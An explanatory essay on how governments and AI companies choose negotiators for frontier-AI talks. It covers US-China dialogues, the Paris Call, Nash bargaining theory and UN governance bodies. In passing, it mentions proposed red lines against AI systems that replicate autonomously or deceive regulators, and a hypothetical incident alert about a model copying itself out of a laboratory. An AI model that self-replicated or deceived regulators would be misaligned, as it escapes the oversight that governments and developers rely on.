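# Who negotiates for states and firms on advanced AI, and how negotiators are chosen

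## What a negotiator is and how bargaining works

Governments and AI companies now negotiate with one another over advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems ("frontier models") and the stronger ones that developers expect to build next. The negotiator may be a finance minister, a diplomat, an official who tests models or a chief executive. Bargaining theory gives reasons to think that the choice of negotiator affects the terms, and sometimes whether there is a deal. How much it matters depends a lot on the subject of the talks.

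### What the talks are about

Warnings are probably the easiest thing to agree on. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. By November the two governments also planned to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), though neither step obliges anyone to slow AI development.

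The Paris Call, which a group of governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, goes somewhat further. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Much of negotiating consists of adding or removing phrases like this. The published copies also differ by a word, since the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety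 and security* (2026) also includes "verification".

Researchers have proposed much more demanding agreements. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centers are and what their internal models can do, partly so that each can judge when restraint has become necessary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. AI would still improve under the cap, through better data and algorithms, and the parties would raise the cap once an agreed condition was met, so they would have to negotiate that condition as well as the cap itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals of this kind. Seven include on-site inspectors, four require an authority's approval before a training run, and two cap chip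 production. The most demanding kind of agreement is a pause, such as the one described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040, with inspectors counting chips in the meantime.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. Those areas of overlap are reasonable places to start talks, but they are weaker evidence of what either government would give up, because the documents were written for domestic audiences and the team collected them in April 2024, before the second Trump administration rescinded the executive order on AI that supplied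 much of the American material.

The parties are an unusual mix of states, companies and civil-society groups. The Dutch government's copy of the Paris Call lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the Canadian copy adds four civil-society signatories. Around 50 people took part in the Paris talks, in person or online. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists heads of government, leaders of AI laboratories and researchers among them.

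### Who acts for whom

The *principal* is the government, company or group that a negotiator represents. The *negotiator* is the person or team that bargains for the principal, and economists often call the negotiator a "delegate" in their models. The *mandate* is what the principal has authorised the negotiator to offer, accept or discuss. Many agreements become binding only after *ratification*, which is approval at home by a legislature, a leader or a board.

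Outsiders usually have to guess at a negotiator's mandate. When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident-alert system to Chinese officials in September 2026, the proposal left out export controls on AI chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent may have had no authority to discuss chips, or he may have had it and preferred to save the subject for later. A Chinese negotiator would see the same proposal in either case, but what they could get by pressing him would be quite different.

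News reports tend to run together several jobs that different people may hold:

- The leader decides whether to accept a deal. In September this meant Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who settled the matter within days of Bessent's proposal.
- The lead negotiator makes and hears offers, within a mandate.
- The technical expert works out what an offer would mean in practice, for example whether inspectors could detect a breach of a proposed cap, and usually has no power to accept or refuse it.
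- The chair runs the meeting, decides whose draft the parties discuss and tells them (and the press) where they seem to agree. A chair need have no stake in the outcome, but often has one.

One person can fill two of these roles. After the Paris talks, Emmanuel Macron announced what the participants had backed, which is the chair's job, and France was also a signatory. A head of government who negotiates in person combines the first two roles, and so cannot say they have to ask someone else first.

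### Official and unofficial talks

Many conversations about AI between Americans and Chinese involve nobody with a mandate. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two diplomacy" for unofficial contacts in 1981, and the usual numbering of tracks follows from it. The US Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* sets out that numbering. Track 1 is governments meeting governments. Track 2 brings together unofficial people from each side, with no government participation. Track 1.5 mixes the two, with officials attending in a personal capacity.

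A conversation's track depends on its participants' authority. A private citizen whom a government appoints to mediate on its behalf is doing Track 1 work, and USIP's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* gives former president Carter as an example. Even a very eminent scientist at a Track 2 meeting cannot commit anyone to anything. An article in Canadian Government Executive objects to calling Track 2 talks "diplomacy" because the people in them "do not represent the state and should not try to".

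According to the *Primer*, unofficial talks let people test ideas that officials cannot or will not raise, and keep a channel open when official talks break down. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began in unofficial talks (Track 2) and were completed in official ones (Track 1). On AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, produced a statement in Beijing that proposed "red lines" against, among other things, AI systems that replicate autonomously or deceive regulators. Siddiqui and colleagues compare this statement with the official record, which includes intergovernmental talks in Geneva and an agreement to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. The scientists' list is more specific to frontier models but is not binding. USIP's specialists think unofficial talks work best with some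 connection to the formal policy process, such as confidential briefings for the officials who will have to take over.

Diplomats devised these categories for states, and companies fit them awkwardly. A chief executive who signs the Paris Call has full authority to commit the company but cannot commit a country.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Explaining how the choice of negotiator changes a deal requires a theory of what the deal would otherwise have been. The standard theory comes from the mathematician John Nash.

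It starts from what happens if talks fail. A party's *reservation value* is what it gets in that case, and so the least it will accept. The *gains from agreement* are how much better off the parties are, taken together, with an agreement than without one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two bargainers and argued that they would choose the deal that maximises the product of their individual gains over no deal. Write *u* for what a party gets from the deal and *d* for its reservation value. Among all the deals available, A and B pick the one that makes

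(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)

as large as possible.

Nash derived the rule of multiplying the parties' gains from conditions that a sensible bargain should meet, and showed that only this rule meets them. The parties should not settle on a deal if another one is better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should still choose it after someone removes other deals from the list. Nash also measures satisfaction in arbitrary units, so doubling all of one party's numbers should not change the deal.

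The proof begins with the deal that has the largest product of gains. Each side's units can be rescaled so that this deal gives each of them a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then offer gains that total more than 2, because some lottery between such a deal and the first one would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit in a longer, symmetrical list that also has no total above 2. On that list, the first two conditions select the deal that gives each side 1. By the third condition, that deal remains the choice when the added deals are removed.

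In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each by his own reckoning, which makes the product 60. This isn't an equal split, and because each man measures value on his own scale, it isn't clear what an equal split would be.

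Money changes which deal the parties make as well as how they divide the gains. If they can pay each other freely, and a unit of payment is worth the same to each, they can pick the deal with the largest total gain and use a payment to divide it. For a given total, the product of their gains is largest when the gains are equal, so they split the total evenly. If Bill and Jack's numbers were dollars, they would leave the ball with Bill, who values it more. That would raise the total gain from 17 to 18, and a payment would give each of them 9.

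In an example with invented numbers, a deal on sharing incident alerts is worth 10 to A and 6 to B, and each gets 0 without it. Splitting the total of 16 equally gives each side 8, so A pays B 2. This split maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which is 10 × 6 = 60 with no payment, 8 × 8 = 64 with a payment of 2, and 7 × 9 = 63 with a payment of 3.

B's fallback might instead be better, perhaps because B has built its own system for detecting AI incidents and needs A's alerts less. The deal is still worth 10 and 6 before any payment, and each side gets its reservation value plus half of the remaining gain.

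| B's reservation value (illustrative) | Gains from agreement | A ends with | B ends with | A pays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 18 | none | 0 | 18 | no deal |

Each unit added to B's fallback moves half a unit from A to B, until there is nothing left to share. B can get the same shift by making failure more painful for A. If A loses 4 when talks fail, and B's fallback is back at 0, the split is again 6 and 10. A threat like this raises the gains from agreement, whereas a better fallback for B lowers them.

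The third row also shows how a payment can secure a deal that one side would otherwise reject. With a fallback of 8, B would turn down a deal that gave it only 6, although the two sides together would be better off by 8. B would accept if A paid it enough to make up the difference. Governments seldom pay cash for such deals, and the payment is more likely to be a concession on another subject, such as a tariff or a license to buy chips. Keeping chip controls out of the talks therefore takes away one of the larger forms of payment the United States has, though it may well be wise for other reasons.

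Nash's formula has held up well as mathematics. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) also approaches the problem by modelling the steps of the negotiation itself. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that the formula still follows without the condition that the parties never overlook a deal better for both, as long as each ends up strictly better off than with no deal. The formula's weakness is its assumptions about the bargainers. Nash assumed that they are highly rational and equally skilled, know fully what the other wants, and bargain for themselves. If two governments fitted this description, it would not matter whom they sent to negotiate.

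### How the negotiator can change the result

In practice, a principal, such as a state or firm, sends a particular person to negotiate, and that person can matter in three ways. The negotiator may have different goals from the principal, may know or believe different things, and may be someone whom people at home believe or obey.

The formula uses the preferences of whoever is bargaining. A finance minister who cares mostly about trade may value incident alerts less than the government as a whole does, and will then offer less to get them. A lower offer can improve the terms or lose the deal. A government might choose such a negotiator deliberately, which economists call strategic delegation.

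Knowledge matters because negotiators base their offers on guesses. If B's reservation value in the illustrative deal is really 10 but A's negotiator thinks it is 0, the negotiator will offer a payment of 2, which would be right if B's value were 0. B would refuse, because the deal would leave it with 8, less than its reservation value. Yet the total of 16 was enough to give B 13 and A 3. A negotiator who understood B's detection system, or had an expert who did, might have seen that such a deal was possible. In negotiations on AI, sometimes neither side knows what the deal is worth, because nobody yet knows how dangerous the next generation of systems will be. The negotiator's own opinion on that question then directly affects the offer.

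The last way concerns what happens after the negotiators reach an agreement. Suppose B must open its data centers to inspectors before A's legislature votes on the agreement. If B doubts that A's negotiator can win the votes, it will ask for more or give the inspectors less access. The same negotiator also has to persuade people at home that the terms were the best available. An expert who understands the models very well but has no standing with the leader may bring back a good agreement that then fails.

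## Who speaks for the United States and China

The United States and China have put very different officials in charge of their AI talks from one round to the next. In Geneva in May 2024, a White House security official and two diplomats led the discussion. In New York in September 2026, the US Treasury secretary and the Chinese vice premier who handles trade with Washington led it. Both times, the governments gave the subject to people who already ran the policy or the talks in which it came up. Neither government seems to have looked for the people who understood AI best.

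### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defense policy. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led for China. Unlike the Americans, Yang was responsible for a region rather than a subject. China could have sent someone from the ministry's Department of Arms Control, so its choice suggests that it saw the meeting largely as part of its relations with Washington.

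The talks achieved little, and analysts disagree about why. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between American technical experts, who came to discuss the most extreme risks, and Chinese foreign-policy experts, who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, gives nearly the opposite account of the American team, saying that generalists from the NSC and the diplomatic service ran the round and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking".

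Both accounts could be true if some experts attended but no agency that tests frontier models had real influence. Sending model testers would help if the problem was missing expertise. But if China had come to talk about chips, better testers would have made little difference until China's aims changed. Singer thinks those aims have begun to change, and mentions that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to Anthropic's.

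In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of mid-2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. Neither the Geneva channel nor the envoy's post outlasted the Biden administration.

### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May put AI back on the official agenda, at least by China's account. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but some weeks later the United States had still issued no matching statement. The White House account dealt mainly with economic ties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. It did adopt China's new description of the relationship as one of "strategic stability". After the summit, the two governments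 also set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment alongside the AI talks.

Reuters reported in July that officials were planning an AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested because it feared that Beijing was pulling ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. A Chinese negotiator who believed this, rightly or not, would have expected the Americans to concede more for an agreement.

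The two sides met in New York on 19–20 September for the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. At a briefing a few days later, covered in CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, China's commerce ministry said that the lead negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had held a first dialogue on AI within the consultations. This must mean the first in that setting or the first under Trump, since the Geneva talks on AI came earlier. The rest of the agenda covered reciprocal tariff cuts, the two new boards and the extension of a trade arrangement from Kuala Lumpur. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry also expected follow-up work to stay within the trade consultations.

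Bessent got the AI talks because they grew out of the trade talks, which the president had already assigned him to lead. He also has a long-standing interest in AI, according to Asia Society, and had warned that attackers could use it against American banks. He Lifeng seems to have got the role in a similar way. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials, and oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) describes him as "China's lead person for China-U.S. economic and trade affairs", a title that doesn't mention AI. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for technology and outranks him. Neither government appears to have explained its choice. My best guess is that both chose for convenience,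 since the two men already met regularly.

Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Each government then published its own wording. The Chinese text here is from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American text is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

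| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Subject | "AI-related risks and benefits" | "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Next meeting | "to be held in November" | by November |
| Incidents | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |

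The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical in substance. According to the White House, the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese texts still use the ordinary word. This difference is probably harmless as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean the same technology. If American officials ever took "SI incidents" to mean only incidents with far more capable systems, the two governments would have agreed to different channels.

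AI is the seventh of eight points on China's official list of outcomes, reproduced in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries will sign. Under this list, AI incidents and military crises would go through separate channels, although a serious AI incident could easily look like a military one at first.

China's foreign ministry still speaks for the country on AI in general, while He Lifeng deals with the Americans. On 28 September, a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough for governing AI globally. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

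### Shenzhen and the missing November meeting

Bessent described the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss keeping humans in command of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

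As of 5 December, no public record shows that the November session of the AI dialogue took place. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as planned for that month. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that the Chinese commerce ministry announced it six days later. That announcement would have been an obvious occasion to mention the AI dialogue if it had met too. Officials may have delayed the session, perhaps until closer to the leaders' next expected meeting in Miami in December, or they may have discussed AI privately in Shenzhen and counted that as the session. No list of participants is public.

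The incident channel is just as vague. Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had pointed out in September that nobody had defined which incidents would count. Staffing matters because whoever receives a warning, for example that a model has copied itself out of a Chinese laboratory, needs to judge quickly whether it is plausible and whom to notify. A trade official could decide whom to notify, but would probably need help assessing the warning.

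Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. One report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), says they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. No known official text from either government contains the phrase. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged the two countries to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It attributes this to Xi alone, and doesn't mention guardrails or the dialogue. In September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He may have changed his mind, or a reporter may have condensed a looser remark. Until an official text appears, it would be a mistake to treat "minimum guardrails" as a commitment.

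### The expertise-authority gap

Bessent and He can reach their presidents, but neither runs an organization that tests frontier models. Asia Society calls the general problem the *expertise-authority gap*, meaning that the people who understand frontier models are not the ones with the power to make commitments. It divides the work of governing AI into five functions and finds that no agency in either country performs all five. The table uses these functions and adds a sixth, control over the release of models.

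| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Institutes in the CnAISDA network |
| National-security review | NSA and other cyber agencies | State-security and public-security ministries; the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | NDRC; industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury for these talks | Foreign ministry; He Lifeng for these talks |
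| Control over release | No agency with general authority | CAC |
| Political approval | Trump | Xi |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their advanced models, but it cannot stop a release. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. Including CAISI in the talks would also be slightly awkward, because it assesses Chinese models too and Americans use its findings to argue about who is ahead.

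CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders announced around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Unlike CAISI, CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University's AI governance institute and Shanghai AI Lab, and it doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. If CAISI wanted to compare methods, it would have to choose a member to approach, and one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. American officials, including CAISI's, have so far had little serious contact with CnAISDA or its members.

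The Energy Department's expertise is narrower. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society suggests that such risks could be among the easier subjects for technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to get these capabilities. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, also lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as risks. Cyber risks are harder to discuss because each side suspects the other of using cyber capabilities against it.

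American security agencies nevertheless have their greatest authority in cyber. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, has technical skill and a lot of influence in Washington. An executive order of June 2026 gave the security agencies the lead, with CAISI's help, in a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. This arrangement narrows the gap for cyber risks, but it doesn't produce an obvious negotiator, because an intelligence agency is an unlikely choice for opening talks with China.

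China has stronger control over the release of AI models than the United States does. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs a mandatory registration system for generative AI services and requires security assessments from developers of large language models. The United States has no general equivalent, though bills before Congress might create one. The CAC, however, developed around controlling information, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Its skill at finding forbidden political content does not necessarily equip it to determine whether a model can design a pathogen.

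Other bodies handle industrial policy. In China the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, has gained influence over AI, mainly through data centers and the supply of chips. In the United States the Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the office that enforces export controls. That office recently barred "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's model Fable 5, over fears that adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. So the department that would have to compare testing methods with the Chinese also restricts what they can buy and use.

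Diplomats have the least authority and the fewest resources. China's foreign ministry lacks the rank and budget to direct the NDRC, the CAC or the military, and it relies on outside scholars for technical advice. The State Department no longer has the envoy who went to Geneva, though it still has an arms control bureau. No diplomat from either country could promise on their own authority that a laboratory would delay a model.

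He Lifeng outranks the foreign ministry, but he doesn't command the whole system. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the CAC and the security apparatus, and Ding Xuexiang coordinates science and technology. Either man might shape Xi's view of an AI agreement without meeting an American negotiator. American officials trying to judge what He Lifeng can deliver would want to know what Cai and Ding think of the agreement, which is hard to find out.

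The gap describes both bureaucracies well, but it is less certain that it explains why talks fail. Asia Society itself treats mistrust and competition as fundamental, and its main precedent is Geneva, which Singer explains differently. Before the September summit, the analysts warned that leaders' support without capable agencies behind it "produces a channel rather than a process". The incident channel has no announced staff, which fits that warning fairly well, though two months is not long for governments to fill posts.

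### The removal of Collin Burns

The gap depends partly on whom a government will trust. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. The White House pushed Burns out four days later. Asia Society attributes the removal to Burns's time at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the Department of War and with David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI. The Commerce Department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

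Burns's removal looks more like political vetting over Anthropic's standing with the administration than a precaution against a conflict of interest. Caution about such appointments is reasonable, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models and its head should be impartial. However, the same concern would apply to people from any major developer, and keeping the official out of decisions about a former employer could often address it. This is one case, and Fall is hardly unqualified. But a few companies employ most of the people who have worked closely with frontier models. If a quarrel with one of them can disqualify its former staff, the government has fewer experts to choose from, and those it does appoint have a reason to be careful about what they tell their superiors.

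### What economic officials can and cannot do

The best reason for having Bessent and He in charge is their access to their presidents. The presidents approved Bessent's incident channel within days. Chhabra, Center and Yang were several steps further from a decision. Negotiators who can find out quickly what their president will accept waste less time on terms that will fail at home, and the other side has more reason to take their offers seriously.

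Economic officials can also offer concessions on other subjects, such as tariffs, in exchange for an AI agreement. The two governments have already agreed to identify $30 billion of goods in each direction for better tariff treatment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), so these officials have small concessions to offer. A diplomat with a mandate for AI alone would have nothing comparable. However, there is no public sign that anyone has yet exchanged a trade concession for one on AI.

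Access to chips would be the most valuable concession, but Singer argues that the United States should refuse any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. One reason to refuse is that the buyer could break a promise to test its models carefully and still keep the chips, and outsiders might struggle to tell. But refusing leaves a trade negotiator with less to offer.

Linking the AI talks to trade exposes them to trade disputes. When He spoke to Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on 6 November, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions. A week later a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while limiting technology exports. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting. The current trade truce runs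 only to 10 January 2027, although the two leaders reportedly agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that separate AI talks would be worth 10 to the two governments together, and that a trade dispute has a 30 percent chance of shutting down everything in the trade channel. Moving the AI talks into that channel would cut their expected value to 7, unless exchanging concessions across subjects made them more productive. To match separate talks, they would need to be worth about 14.3 when they ran, because 70 percent of 14.3 is 10. But separate talks can collapse too, as the Geneva channel did. If the chance of that were 20 percent, their expected value would be 8, and the combined talks would need to be worth only about 11.4.

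By Singer's account, the Chinese raised export controls in Geneva, where the foreign ministry was in charge, so economic officials shouldn't be blamed for bringing chips into the conversation. China will probably raise the controls with anyone Washington sends. With Bessent, the American negotiator might now be able to do something about them, so China has more reason to keep asking.

The other weakness is staff. The Treasury is not traditionally a major player on AI, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small team to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. Time is also short, and ministers may have to prepare for summit talks on soybeans and tariffs as well as AI. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may prefer to start with something easy.

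### The case for arms-control diplomats

The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability is the obvious alternative on the American side. Its responsibilities already include escalation, strategic stability and emerging technology, and in China the foreign ministry's arms-control officials handle some AI questions. The incident channel, which people have compared to the Cold War "red telephone", suits arms-control officials particularly well. Deciding what counts as an incident, who must report it and how fast is close to their usual work. They also wouldn't be negotiating tariffs at the same time, which could distract them from AI.

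Critics doubt that the arms-control approach fits the rest of the agenda. Asia Society's analysts think it may prove unworkable for rules on testing and releasing frontier models, because so many commercial interests are involved. Private firms build these systems and update them constantly, and the same model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in a power grid. China's arms-control diplomats would also share the foreign ministry's weakness. They could negotiate a text, but they would need someone of He Lifeng's rank or higher to make other agencies follow it.

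Each government could use more than one kind of negotiator. Asia Society expects separate layers to emerge over a year or two, with technical bodies comparing tests while security officials and diplomats supervise. Bessent and He could keep seeking approval from their leaders and let people with more time define an incident. Neither government put arms-control diplomats in charge in 2024 or 2026, so whether they would do this better is still untested.

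## Who speaks in multilateral and unofficial talks

When Washington and Beijing negotiate alone, each picks its own people and the two delegations write the text together. With 100 or more governments, a few people have to write the draft and run the meetings, many governments let someone else speak for them, and the rule for approving a text can matter more than who takes part. The main examples of such talks on AI are the United Nations' new dialogue on civilian AI and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

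### Delegations, blocs and chairs

Most people who speak for governments at the UN are career diplomats. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that began in July 2026, governments take part through their missions to the UN. A large mission can assign someone to AI full time and bring in officials from the capital. In a small mission, the diplomat who covers AI may also cover trade, health and outer space.

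Speaking through a bloc saves a country work and gives its position more weight. When the General Assembly debated the appointment of a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, which represents more than 130 developing countries, and Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Countries usually get this job by rotation rather than for their knowledge of AI. The members agree on a position beforehand, so the speaker can make few concessions without consulting them again.

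A bloc's statement doesn't determine how its members will vote, though. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the Group of 77, but Paraguay voted against appointing the panel and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine abstained too, then joined the statement from Cyprus that welcomed the panel. Someone who persuades a bloc's speaker may still have to persuade some of its members.

The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue. So far they have all been ambassadors to the UN, from El Salvador and Estonia for 2026 and from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea for 2027. The scientific panel elects its own co-chairs. For resolutions, the Assembly's president usually asks two ambassadors to act as *co-facilitators*, who consult the other governments and revise the draft until they think it will pass. Spain and Costa Rica did this for the resolution that created the Dialogue and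 the panel.

### Why control of the draft matters

Delegates have limited time and goodwill, so they tend to fight over the few phrases they care about most and accept the rest of a draft. Whoever writes the draft therefore gets much of what they want by default. Governments behave as if the job is worth having. Australia and Turkey ended a long contest over the COP31 climate summit by agreeing that Turkey would preside and Australia would run the negotiations.

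A good drafter gains something whether a draft needs consensus or only a majority, but how much depends on the voting rule. Suppose three states are negotiating how strict rules should be, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10. Their ideal levels are 2, 5 and 9, and each will accept any draft that is closer to its ideal than 0 is. The first state will therefore accept anything below 4, the second anything below 10, and the third anything above 0. If all three must agree, the most reluctant state sets the upper limit, so a drafter who wants strict rules can get almost 4, while one who wants lax rules can write 1. If two votes are enough, the strict drafter can get almost 10.

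The UN resolution went through at least four revisions. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) shows that by the fourth, in July 2025, the preamble limited the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain", which left military AI to other forums. Other changes were much smaller. For example, a June draft from the United Nations (2025) called for a "criteria-based open call" for panel members, and the final version called for a "published" one.

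At the Dialogue itself, the co-chairs control the text in a different way. The Dialogue is "not a negotiating forum", so it ends with a co-chairs' summary that no government has to approve. The 2026 summary listed four areas where views were converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for international cooperation. The list has no separate entry for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", although that was one of the meeting's four themes. The delegations may have disagreed about safety, or the co-chairs may have thought other subjects mattered more. A negotiated text would at least have shown which governments objected.

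The co-chairs also chose the session leaders. In a letter published by the United Nations (2026), they reported 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organizations, which they judged on expertise, seniority and regional and gender balance, among other things. They paired a minister with an outsider for each theme. Costa Rica's science minister and the head of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, led the session on safety. The other ministers came from Gabon, Trinidad and Tobago, and Spain. None of the four governments oversees a leading frontier developer. That makes sense for a forum meant to include everyone, but it limited what the session leaders could promise.

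### The UN's scientific panel

The panel's 40 members assess research on AI and report to the Dialogue each year, but do not recommend particular policies. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly, chosen for expertise, range of disciplines, and balance between regions and sexes, with no more than two from any country. Governments could nominate candidates, but members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

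IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists the members' countries. By UN regional group, 15 members come from Western Europe and its associated states (including the United States, Canada and Australia), 10 from Asia and the Pacific, 8 from Africa, 4 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 from Eastern Europe. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Africa has a fifth of the panel's seats, which is less than its share of UN member states (more than a quarter) but probably well above its share of published AI research.

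The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires one of the panel's two co-chairs to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

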